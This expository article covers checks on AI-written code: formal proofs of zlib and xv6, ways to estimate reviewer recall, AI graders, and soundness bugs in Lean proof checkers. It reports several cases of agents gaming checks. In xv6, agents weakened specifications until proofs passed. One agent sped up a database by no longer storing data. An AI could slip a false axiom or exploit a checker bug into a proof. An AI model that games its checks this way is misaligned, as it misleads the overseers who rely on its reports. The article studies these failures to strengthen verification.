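A formal property may describe only part of a program's behaviour, so writing a reference in logic doesn't automatically make it stronger. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives an example from Zstandard, a compression format whose decoder builds a table of numbered rows. The published standard contains three sample tables. The blog's author tested the program against those and had a language model prove four properties of every table it could build, including that the table has the right size and the right number of rows for each symbol. But shuffling the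 rows of a correct table would preserve all four properties and make the decoder misread ordinary files. Comparison with the three samples would expose the shuffling, so a reviewer is better off with both the samples and the proofs.

The more precise references also require more translation. The client can confirm the sentence in the first row but may be unable to read the formula in the last row.

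### How a proof covers every input

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. It requires the code, the property written in logic, and a proof. A program called a proof checker then checks each step of the proof.

Leaving holidays aside, the calculator's property could be that for every date *d*, the program skips *d* exactly when weekday(*d*) ≥ 5. There are seven weekday numbers, so the proof has seven cases. With the faulty line `>= 6`, only the case for day 5, Saturday, fails, because the program should skip the date but counts it. No valid proof exists, and the failed case shows where the fault is. With `>= 5`, all seven cases succeed, so the property holds for every date.

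The proof can then extend to whole ranges by induction, adding one day at a time. For an empty range, the program correctly returns zero. If its count is correct for some range, it stays correct when the range grows by a day, because the program's count and the true count both rise by one if the new day is a working day, and neither changes otherwise. The count is therefore correct for ranges of any length, so a finite proof covers infinitely many inputs.

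In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. With ordinary code, a plausible mistake may go unnoticed.

### A verified version of zlib

One of the first demonstrations on widely used software involved zlib, a compression library written in C. De Moura reported in February 2026 that Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops the Lean language, had used Claude to convert zlib to Lean. Claude had no special training in proving theorems and received little human guidance.

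Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format. That version then passed zlib's existing tests. Next, Claude proved some of its properties as theorems. The fourth step, a faster version with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still under way. The main theorem comes down to this:

decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*, if *data* is smaller than 2³⁰ bytes

If you compress any sequence of bytes smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) at any level, decompressing the result will succeed and return exactly the original bytes. The AI chose the size limit because it was enough to complete the proof, and the limit is unrelated to the format.

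The theorem leaves out a good deal:

- It doesn't require the compressed data to be any smaller. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the equation.
- It covers only data that this compressor produced. If the compressor and decompressor misread the zlib standard in the same way, the errors could cancel out, and the program might still fail on files from elsewhere. The existing tests provide some evidence against this, but only for the files they include.
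- It sets no limit on time or memory.
- It applies to the new Lean program and gives no assurance about the C library that other software still uses.

A later test of the program found faults in code that its proofs did not cover. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author removed the theorems and documentation and had a Claude agent look for faults. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the code on more than 105 million generated inputs. It found no memory faults in the Lean code itself, but it did find that the program ran out of memory and crashed when given a 156-byte archive file that was listed as containing several exabytes of data. No theorem covered the part of the program that reads archive files. The agent also found a memory fault in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on.

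A stronger theorem would state that the program conforms to the published standard. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Anthropic has used Claude to prove this of the Linux kernel's zlib code and the standard for the zlib format. If the compressor and decompressor shared a misreading of the standard, the errors would no longer cancel out, unless whoever translated the standard into logic had misread it too.

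### From twenty person-years to a few months

Until recently, proving ordinary software correct was too expensive, because most companies would lose less money from the bugs than they would spend on the proof. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to Kleppmann, it had 8,700 lines of C by 2009, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That comes to 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code.

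In 2026, two MIT researchers verified xv6, a teaching operating system of similar size, with the help of AI agents. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes their proof.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 | 6,657 |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 |
| Time | 20 person-years | 102 days, with many AI agents |

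Even if both researchers had worked on it every day, the xv6 proof would have taken them less than one person-year. The comparison is rough, because the two projects proved different properties and the MIT researchers are experts who wrote about three times as much text to the agents as their long paper contains. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. The final theorem guarantees, among other things, that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of the listed errors. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy this guarantee, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it responds. The theorem doesn't rule out one program reading another's data.

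Larger projects followed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET reports that Claude turned existing tests into formal specifications and proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a memory failure. Claude also found hundreds of bugs. These guarantees are valuable, but a program that gives wrong results, such as a calculator that wrongly counts Saturdays, could still meet them all. At Google DeepMind, AI agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions, according to Kohli and Chaudhuri's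 *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026).

AI agents do not yet routinely succeed at writing code and proving that it meets its specification. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 software projects with human-reviewed specifications and asked for both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27. For ten projects, no agent tested succeeded, whether or not it was given working code to start from.

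### Whether the specification is the right one

A proof shows that code meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. If the formula for the calculator is weekday(*d*) ≤ 5, with Monday numbered 0, an AI can write code that wrongly counts Saturdays and prove it correct. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification has become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Their employer sells formal verification, but recent projects support their claim.

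Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, supervised AI agents that wrote security software and completed 49,280 small proofs about it. Checking the software against references the agents had not written revealed two faults. In a program for encrypted connections, an agent had swapped two fields in the calculation of the keys. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the fault surfaced only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, a widely used program. The other fault was in an encoder that was right for the smallest of several settings but wrong for the larger ones, which published test values revealed.

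Requirements that seem too obvious to write down are easy to overlook. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed all its tests. A proof would not have caught the problem either, unless someone had specified that the data must be kept.

Errors also survive careful review. Ye and colleagues allowed agents to submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that the reference code violated it. While the researchers were preparing the benchmark, these proofs exposed several mistakes they had missed when checking by hand. Such proofs can reveal contradictions, but they would not catch a consistent specification that used the wrong calendar.

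The client knows the office's working days but probably can't write the specification in logic, so an AI is the obvious translator. That can make the check circular again, because an AI that wrongly treats Saturday as a business day can put the same error into both the specification and the code, then prove that they agree. Kleppmann considers the loss of meaning in such translations a manageable risk. It is easier to manage when the specification is short enough for a person to read in full, as the calculator's is.

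The AI may also weaken a specification to make its work easier. Early in the xv6 project, agents changed what functions had to do so that the proofs would succeed, and some of the resulting requirements were empty. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved specifications into separate files, which made it clearer to the agents what not to change. Near the end, the researchers learned that a theorem about crash recovery was worthless because it assumed every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

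Newer systems impose stricter controls. *GenDB-V* (2026), which generates database software, checks that the agent has proved the exact property requested without skipping steps. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system that protects its specifications from the agents. These controls stop an agent from changing what it has to prove, but they also preserve any mistakes in the original specification.

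To find those mistakes, somebody has to compare the specification with something outside it. Senjak (2018) wrote a formal specification of Deflate, the compression method inside zlib, but acknowledged that nobody could prove it correct and instead tested it on a standard collection of files. The calculator's client could do something similar without reading any logic. An engineer could work out what the specification gives for 7 to 13 December, tell the client that the answer is six, and ask whether the office is open on Saturdays.

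## How to measure a reviewer when nobody knows all the faults

A reviewer with the right specification can still miss faults, and calculating its recall requires knowing how many real faults exist. A tester can find that number for the business-day calculator by trying every range of dates, but it is unknown for a 100,000-line compiler that nobody has read. A reviewer that reports four real faults in the compiler may have found four out of five or four out of 400, and its report would look the same either way.

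Researchers have four ways to measure a reviewer without knowing the total number of faults. They plant faults, use faults that people have already found, compare the findings of two reviewers, or have people audit a sample of the code that the reviewer passed. Each method relies on conditions that real software often doesn't meet.

### Planting faults

If an examiner plants 50 faults and the reviewer reports 40 of them, the reviewer's recall on planted faults is 80%. The examiner can use this rate to estimate how many natural faults (ones nobody planted) the reviewer missed. Suppose the reviewer also correctly reports 20 natural faults. If it finds both kinds equally often, those 20 are 80% of the natural faults, so there are about 25 in all and five remain hidden. But if natural faults are harder to find and the reviewer finds only 40% of them, there are 50 in all and 30 remain hidden.

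AI systems can plant faults with little effort, but they often do it clumsily. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) reports that several language models added faults that were too simple and easy to notice. Some of GPT-4's faults in an older collection, DebugBench, even included a comment identifying the bug. The researchers got better results by training a model on correct and faulty versions of programs that people had written, and by asking it for only the edit instead of the whole faulty program. This makes the planted faults look more like human mistakes, but an AI author may make different mistakes.

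The number of faults in a file also affects the share a reviewer finds. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on C files with one to nine security flaws each. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in files with one, 55% in files with three and 39% in files with nine. The models are small and old by late-2026 standards, but any reviewer that tends to stop after a few findings will score worse on files with many faults. Song planted five faults in each short piece of work and might have measured a higher recall by planting only one.

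Examiners can avoid artificial faults by restoring real ones that somebody has fixed. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami et al., 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers restored 15 to 29 real mistakes in each of four requirements documents. These faults are realistic, but they include only mistakes that somebody had already found.

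### Faults that people have already found

Most of the benchmarks described earlier have the same limitation, as does OpenAI's test on known faults in its own code, but researchers can confirm that the faults in them are real. Yang, Yang and colleagues ran the same attack on a program before the faulty change, after it, and after the repair, and required the flaw to appear only in the second version. Automatic checks, mostly of this kind, confirmed 217 of their 265 cases, and people settled the other 48. Yang, He and colleagues used language models to filter old bug reports, then examined a random sample of 40 of the resulting cases. They judged 37 (92.5%) to be concrete faults that a reviewer could have detected, though with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval runs from 80% to 97%.

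A list of known faults leaves out the faults nobody noticed. Yang, He and colleagues report that human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1% of the faults in their benchmark. This total consists of the half that people had caught before merging and the faults in the other half that Opus 5 caught. It excludes any faults in the same changes that neither reviewers nor users noticed.

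Such a list also gives a reviewer no credit for finding faults that are not on it. In *Active-SWE* (2026), coding agents looked for faults without a bug report to guide them, and human experts compared the valid findings with the recorded faults. Only 48% of Claude Opus 4.8's valid findings and 9.6% of GPT-5.5's were already recorded. But GPT-5.5 found more valid faults, averaging 3.0 to Claude Opus 4.8's 1.2. A benchmark that counted every unlisted finding as a false alarm would have penalised the agent that found more valid faults.

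*PROBE* (2026) reports that agents find different faults from those that maintainers fix. When researchers ran the same model repeatedly, the findings that recurred most often were the most likely to match a human finding. Known faults therefore seem to over-represent those that a model finds easily. Most known faults are also honest mistakes. An author may deliberately mislead a reviewer, so accuracy on these faults does not measure how well the reviewer withstands deception.

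### Estimating the total from two reviewers

In capture-recapture, biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Takamatsu and colleagues recount that software researchers have used the method since 1992 to estimate the number of faults, treating each inspector's findings as one catch.

Suppose reviewer A finds 30 faults, reviewer B finds 25, and 15 are in both lists. A found 15 of B's 25 faults, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all the faults, its 30 faults are 60% of the total, and the total is 50. In general, if the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ faults with *m* in common, the total is

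*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The two reviewers have found 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 different faults out of an estimated 50, so about 10 remain undetected. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) explain in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* that a team can use such an estimate to decide whether to inspect the work again.

The estimate is right only if A finds the faults B found no more often than the ones B missed. Take the earlier example of 1,000 faults, half of them easy and half hard, with each reviewer missing 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each finds about 700, and both find the same 530, of which 405 are easy and 125 hard. The formula gives 700 × 700 / 530, or about 925. Since the reviewers have found 870 different faults between them, the estimate implies that about 55 remain unseen, when the true number is 130.

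More generally, let *p*_A and *p*_B be the probabilities that the reviewers find a given fault. On average, *n*₁ is *N* × mean *p*_A, *n*₂ is *N* × mean *p*_B, and *m* is *N* × mean(*p*_A × *p*_B). The formula therefore gives about

*N* × (mean *p*_A × mean *p*_B) / (mean *p*_A × mean *p*_B + Cov(*p*_A, *p*_B))

The same covariance appears in Littlewood and Miller's formula for misses. It is positive when the reviewers tend to find the same faults, which makes the estimate too low, and negative when they tend to find different ones, which makes the estimate too high.

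If neither reviewer can see a certain kind of fault, the estimate leaves those faults out. Suppose the code in the first example contains 20 more faults that neither reviewer can see, perhaps because both misnumber Python's weekdays. The counts are still 30, 25 and 15, and the estimate is still 50. But the true total is 70, and the reviewers have missed 30 faults instead of 10.

The results of Yang, Yang and colleagues allow a test on real flaws. Of their 265 security flaws, GPT-6 Sol found 202 and GPT-5.6 Sol found 148, with 144 in common. The formula gives a total of 208. The two models had found 206 different flaws, so a team relying on the estimate would think that about two were left, when there were actually 59. Both models come from OpenAI, but the estimate can also be too low when the reviewers come from different companies. Song's counts for Claude and GPT-5.4 give a total of 102,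 but Song had planted 150.

More reviewers make the estimate better. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial. Briand, El Emam and colleagues recommend a method called the jackknife, which allows for some faults being harder to find. Its simplest form takes the number of different faults found by *k* reviewers and adds (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number found by only one of them. For the two OpenAI models, that gives 206 + 62/2 = 237, which is closer to 265 but still too low. No such method can count faults that every reviewer is certain to miss.

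False alarms instead raise the estimate. If five of A's 30 reports and five of B's 25 are wrong, and none of the wrong ones match, then A found 25 real faults and B found 20, with 15 in common, and the estimated total is 33 instead of 50. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect in an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where they had a complete index of which parts of the proof used which others. Of the uses found by a text search, 82% were real, and combining the search with the index gave an estimate 22% above the true number. With AI reviewers, somebody therefore has to confirm each reported fault and decide which reports describe the same one before applying the formula.

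There may be no fixed total number of faults to estimate. In *PROBE*, on average only about 60% of the findings from one run appeared in another run of the same model. *PROBE* describes the results as a stable core of findings plus an endless supply of rare ones. If so, the count keeps growing with more runs, and the total depends on how rare or trivial a fault can be and still be counted.

### Auditing the changes that passed

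People can closely examine a random sample of the changes that the reviewer passed, instead of estimating the total number of faults. The formula for the number of clean tests applies here too. Since ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is about 298.1, 299 audits without a faulty change show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the passed changes are faulty. If the auditors find one faulty change among the 299, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

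This limit applies to the passed changes, so it doesn't give recall directly. Suppose a reviewer examines 10,000 changes, correctly rejects 1,000 and passes 9,000. If at most 1% of those 9,000 are faulty, it missed at most 90 faulty changes and caught at least 1,000 of 1,090, or about 92%. If the author is more careful, the reviewer might correctly reject only 50. The same 1% limit then allows about 100 faulty changes among the 9,950 that passed, so the reviewer may have caught only a third of the faulty changes.

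The auditors also have to recognise a fault when they see one. If they recognise only half of the faulty changes, they need about twice as many clean audits to support the 1% limit. If they never recognise a certain kind of fault, no number of audits is enough for that kind. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) shows how to estimate the defect rate and the inspectors' detection rate together, but the method needs data from several items.

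Ordinary human review is too weak to serve as the audit, since it had already missed half of the faults in the benchmark by Yang, He and colleagues. Auditors need the specification, a way to run the code and plenty of time. The median change in that benchmark has 189 added and removed lines. At the careful reading pace given earlier, which people can keep up for about an hour a day, one person would need most of a working year to read 299 such changes. By then the developer may have replaced the reviewer with a newer model, and the result would not apply to it.

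An audit is still the most direct of these measurements, because it can reveal faults nobody has listed. It works least well on code the auditors can't follow, since they then have to rely on tests whose correct results they may not know.

### CR-Bench and its AI grader

Whichever list of faults researchers use, they need to check whether each of a reviewer's comments describes a fault on it. Reviewers write thousands of comments, so researchers usually give this job to another AI, called a grader or judge. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, March 2026) describes one such setup, built at the software company Nutanix.

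The researchers started from SWE-Bench, a collection of real GitHub problem reports and the edits that fixed them. For each fix, they found which earlier changes had last touched the lines it removed, and kept only the cases that traced back to exactly one change. A language model then dropped cases that a more careful review could not have prevented, rewrote each remaining problem report as a short description of the fault, and labelled the fault's cause, effect and severity. This left 584 faults, including a smaller set of 174 that the researchers also checked by hand.

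Two kinds of reviewer examined the 174 changes. The single-shot reviewer read each change once and wrote its comments. The Reflexion reviewer did the same, then went back over its comments with instructions to look for faults it had missed.

The grader, CR-Evaluator, is Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a fixed set of instructions. It receives each comment with a description of the known fault and the names of the files that the fix changed. It labels a comment a bug hit if the comment concerns the known fault, a valid suggestion if it makes a sound point about something else, and noise if it is wrong, irrelevant or impossible to act on. The grader can compare a comment with the known fault, but it can't check whether a suggestion about something else is true because it doesn't receive the code.

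Pereira and colleagues calculated recall, precision and F1 from these labels, counting only bug hits as real finds. They also calculated two other measures:

- The usefulness rate is the share of comments that are either bug hits or valid suggestions.
- The signal-to-noise ratio is the number of bug hits and valid suggestions divided by the number of noise comments. It adds no new information, because a usefulness rate of *U* always gives a ratio of *U* / (1 − *U*).

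| Reviewer | Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Usefulness | Signal to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 83.6% | 5.11 |
| Single-shot | GPT-5 mini | 18.4% | 3.5% | 5.9% | 74.3% | 2.89 |
| Reflexion | GPT-5.2 | 32.8% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 66.1% | 1.95 |
| Reflexion | GPT-5 mini | 27.6% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 47.7% | 0.91 |

Precision is so low mainly because each change has only one known fault. The figures for single-shot GPT-5.2 imply about 1,320 comments, or seven to eight per change. Even if one of those comments had identified the known fault in every change, precision would have been only about 13%.

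When GPT-5.2 went back over its comments, its recall rose by almost six points but its usefulness rate fell by more than 17. Pereira and colleagues concluded that a reviewer pushed to find more faults also produces more noise. They reported no comparison of the grader's labels with human ones, so this conclusion depends entirely on the judgement of Claude, the grader.

### Who checks the grader

The group's next study reversed this conclusion. In November, Pereira and colleagues found that the Reflexion reviewer did better on both recall and usefulness with every model they tried. But the grader now had instructions to label a comment as noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful, so the reversal may have come partly from more generous grading.

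The same study shows how much the results depend on the grader. Three models graded the same comments under three sets of instructions. The table gives the share of single-shot GPT-5.2's comments that each grader counted as useful.

| Grader | Balanced instructions | Strict instructions | Lenient instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.7% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.1% | 94.3% | 35.4% |
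| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.8% | 41.1% | 15.4% |

The usefulness rate ranged from 15% to 99%, even though the comments were identical. Two of the graders gave their lowest scores under the instructions meant to be lenient. Scores for finding the known fault varied less, from 22% to 31%.

This time, two software engineers and a technical director at Nutanix also checked some of the grades, by labelling 60 of the roughly 1,600 comments from one reviewer. Claude agreed with the majority on 43 of them (71.7%) and with all three people on 17. The three people often disagreed with each other too, with each pair giving the same label to between 48% and 75% of the comments. Pereira and colleagues also ran a statistical test of whether Claude could replace one of the three. Claude passed only when they gave it a sizeable allowance for being cheaper than a person. They did not check the other two graders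 against people.

Graders seem more reliable when they only have to decide whether a report matches a known fault. Yang, He and colleagues compared the majority vote of three models with human labels on 40 samples. The agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the security benchmark by Yang, Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. Two graders can agree and both be wrong, so the researchers checked 25 randomly chosen agreements and found all of the verdicts correct. By the formula for clean tests, the error rate could still be as high as 11%. A language model helped with this check, but the researchers reviewed each result by hand.

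If researchers know how often a grader errs, they can correct for it. Let *s* be the share of real finds that the grader credits and *f* the share of misses that it credits by mistake. A reviewer with recall *R* then gets a score of *Rs* + (1 − *R*)*f*, so

*R* = (score − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

A score of 33% means the true recall is 37% if *s* is 80% and *f* is 5%, but 27% if *s* is 95% and *f* is 10%. To measure *s* and *f*, researchers need correctly graded comments. If they get those grades from another AI, they need to know its error rates too, and measuring those also requires correctly graded comments.

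Each extra level saves work. People can label 60 comments instead of 1,600, and comparing a comment with a described fault is easier than finding the fault. But related models may make the same mistakes at several levels. In the November study, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the descriptions of the faults, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models that graded comments against them. At some level, researchers have to accept a judgement that no other grader has checked. In these three studies, that judgement came from a few people who looked at between 40 and 60 cases.

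## Proof checkers and where the chain of checking ends

When one AI grades another, somebody has to check the grader, and then whoever or whatever checked the grader. A formal proof can cut this chain of checking short. The AI supplies a proof along with its program, and a proof checker, which has no AI in it, checks the proof. People who rely on the result then have to trust the checker and a few other things, but not the AI.

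### A checker small enough to audit

Some claims come with evidence that is much easier to check than to find. Suppose an AI reports that 8,051 is not prime. Confirming this from scratch means trying one divisor after another. If the AI adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone can confirm the claim with a single multiplication, whether the AI calculated the factors, copied them or guessed.

A formal proof does the same for far more complicated claims. Lean stores each proof as data that records the rule each step uses and what the step applies it to. The kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. It would reject any attempted proof that the business-day calculator is correct with the faulty `>= 6`, because the proof would fail at the Saturday case.

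*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* recommends a kernel of a few thousand lines, which people can audit completely, so that nothing else, including the AI, has to be trusted. At the careful reading pace given earlier, one person could read 3,000 lines in ten hours. The audit doesn't have to be repeated for each proof, because the same kernel checks them all, whereas an AI reviewer's recall has to be measured again for each new model and each kind of code. The kernel's recall doesn't need estimating, because a working kernel accepts a theorem only if the proof is complete.

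Even so, a calculator with an accepted proof could be wrong for several reasons:

- The theorem may not be what the client needs. It might describe a calendar on which Saturdays count.
- The proof may rest on a bad axiom, a statement that it assumes without proof. An AI could add "this calculator is correct" as an axiom and then prove the theorem in one line.
- The checker may contain a fault and accept an invalid proof.
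- A compiler may introduce a fault when it turns the source code of the checker, or of the calculator, into the machine code that actually runs.
- The hardware may make a mistake.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain ordinary mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. That is a sensible default even if the AI doesn't intend to cheat. A system that tries thousands of approaches until Lean accepts one could find a bug in the checker by accident, much as an AI that writes code can end up fitting it to its tests.

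### A proof that nobody had read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, split into 175,187 files called modules. One person reading carefully for an hour a day would need about 155 years to read it all.

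The Lean community accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that both the statement and the proof are correct. The community applied four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before the release, and looks forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas.

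**The statement is correct.** It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It takes one line and concerns the zeta function ζ:

for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, … and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2

Small details matter in a formal statement. Xena gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

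**The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same file of exported proof steps.

A theorem can have the right name but prove something different if its definitions have been altered. The community therefore wrote a separate file that stated the Riemann hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two independent tools, `comparator` and the compare mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly the same statement. Sutherland (2026) also confirmed, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the compiled copies of 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, so nobody had changed a Mathlib definition that the statement depends on.

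**The proof is valid.** Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who ran the checks with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, listed the axioms behind the main theorem and found only Lean's three standard ones. They state that logically equivalent propositions are equal, that one can choose an element from anything non-empty, and that related objects become equal when they are grouped together. Several checkers then went through the proof. By the evening of 20 November, their results were as follows:

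| Checker | Language | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | Accepted all 175,187 modules; a second run, on the exported proof, was still going |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Lean | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |
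| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean | Lean and Rust | Declined, because these older versions did not support one data type in the proof |

These two checkers stopped without a verdict, as a checker should when it reaches something it can't handle, and did not reject the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the official kernel, con-ron and several third-party checkers had also accepted the exported proof by the following day.

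The export matters because Lean source can run arbitrary code while it compiles. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author compiled it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine, in case the code deleted files. An export contains only definitions and proof steps, so malicious code in the source can't interfere with checkers that read the export. The export for the Riemann hypothesis was 61.6 gigabytes.

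The community therefore accepted an AI's work because of what people knew about one line of mathematics and a handful of checkers, without having to estimate how often Claude makes mistakes. But four months earlier, two of those checkers had accepted a false proof.

### AI models find faults in the checkers

Faults that make a proof checker accept falsehoods are rare, so tests seldom catch them. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, observes that they tend to be errors the developer never thought of, so nobody wrote a test for them. Besides testing, Carneiro recommends independently reimplementing the checker and formally verifying it. Users never reported such a fault in Lean 3's kernel, but Lean 4 added features to the kernel, partly for speed, and these introduced some faults.

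On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd, eventually reaches 1 from any positive whole number. The official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited separate faults in the two checkers.

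The official kernel's fault concerned nested types, such as a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a type into a simpler auxiliary one. If a parameter of the original type wasn't used in its contents, the conversion dropped it and the kernel never checked it, so somebody could put an invalid expression there. Nanoda did check that parameter, but the old version failed to verify a type name elsewhere, so it would accept the particular expression hidden from the official kernel.

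Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false". Any statement follows from a contradiction, so an affected kernel could have accepted any theorem, including one stating that the Saturday fault is correct. The Lean developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

Nanoda's developers had fixed the fault in their checker a week before that report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such faults. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more and found several other mistakes in the official kernel, all of which nanoda caught.

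In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike of faults in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof systems. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked to, so the danger of such cheating remained theoretical. A checker for untrusted proofs must still withstand it, because the checker is designed so that nobody has to trust the proof's author.

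In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), a long-time developer of the rival proof system Isabelle, draws the harsher conclusion that Lean's kernel does too much. Systems built on simpler logics derive features such as recursive data types from a few basic principles. They do this outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. The derivations are tedious, but they leave less code to trust. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had faults too.

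Paulson also knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a main kernel had missed. De Moura's account of Selsam's search, published two days later, describes several, but in those cases an expert was looking for faults and nobody was trying to pass off a false theorem. The best evidence for using a second checker is that the false Collatz disproof needed a separate fault in each checker, and that anyone using the current version of nanoda would have been safe.

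Since then, the number of checkers has grown. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs checkers on the same tests, listed 36 in early December 2026. Its tests include invalid proofs that a checker should reject, including one that uses the trick behind the Collatz disproof. But the checkers are not all independent. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page warns that the two probably share other bugs. As with AI reviewers, when checkers' failures are correlated, adding another catches fewer new errors than its own error rate suggests.

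### con-leche, a checker with its own proof

A correct proof that a checker never accepts a false theorem would rule out whole classes of faults, including those nobody has thought of. From 30 July, with Claude's help, Breitner first built something less ambitious, a checker that justified each of its steps in a simpler system of set theory. Each accepted proof would have come with a second proof in set theory, so users would not have had to trust the checker as a whole. The checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but building the second proof made it too slow for practical use.

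Its successor, con-leche, needs only one proof, which is about the checker itself and applies to everything it checks. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche is the first checker for Lean that is written in Lean and has a proof of consistency. It can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

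The theorem about con-leche states that every collection of definitions and proofs it accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, this means one can translate everything in the collection into sets so that all the rules hold. A true statement becomes a set with one element, a false statement becomes the empty set, and a proof of a statement becomes an element of its set. If con-leche accepted a proof of a false statement, the empty set would have an element, which is impossible. The theorem therefore covers programming mistakes in con-leche and, as Breitner notes, possible flaws in Lean's logic.

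Lean's official kernel checks the proof about con-leche. This is partly circular, because the kernel's faults were the reason for writing con-leche, and one of them could in principle have let an invalid proof through. Other checkers can check the same proof, which would limit the damage. Claude's involvement is another weakness, because Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, wrote one of the checkers that accepted it, and helped Sutherland run the checks. The evidence would be much weaker if con-leche had been the only checker, but the official kernel and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted the proof.

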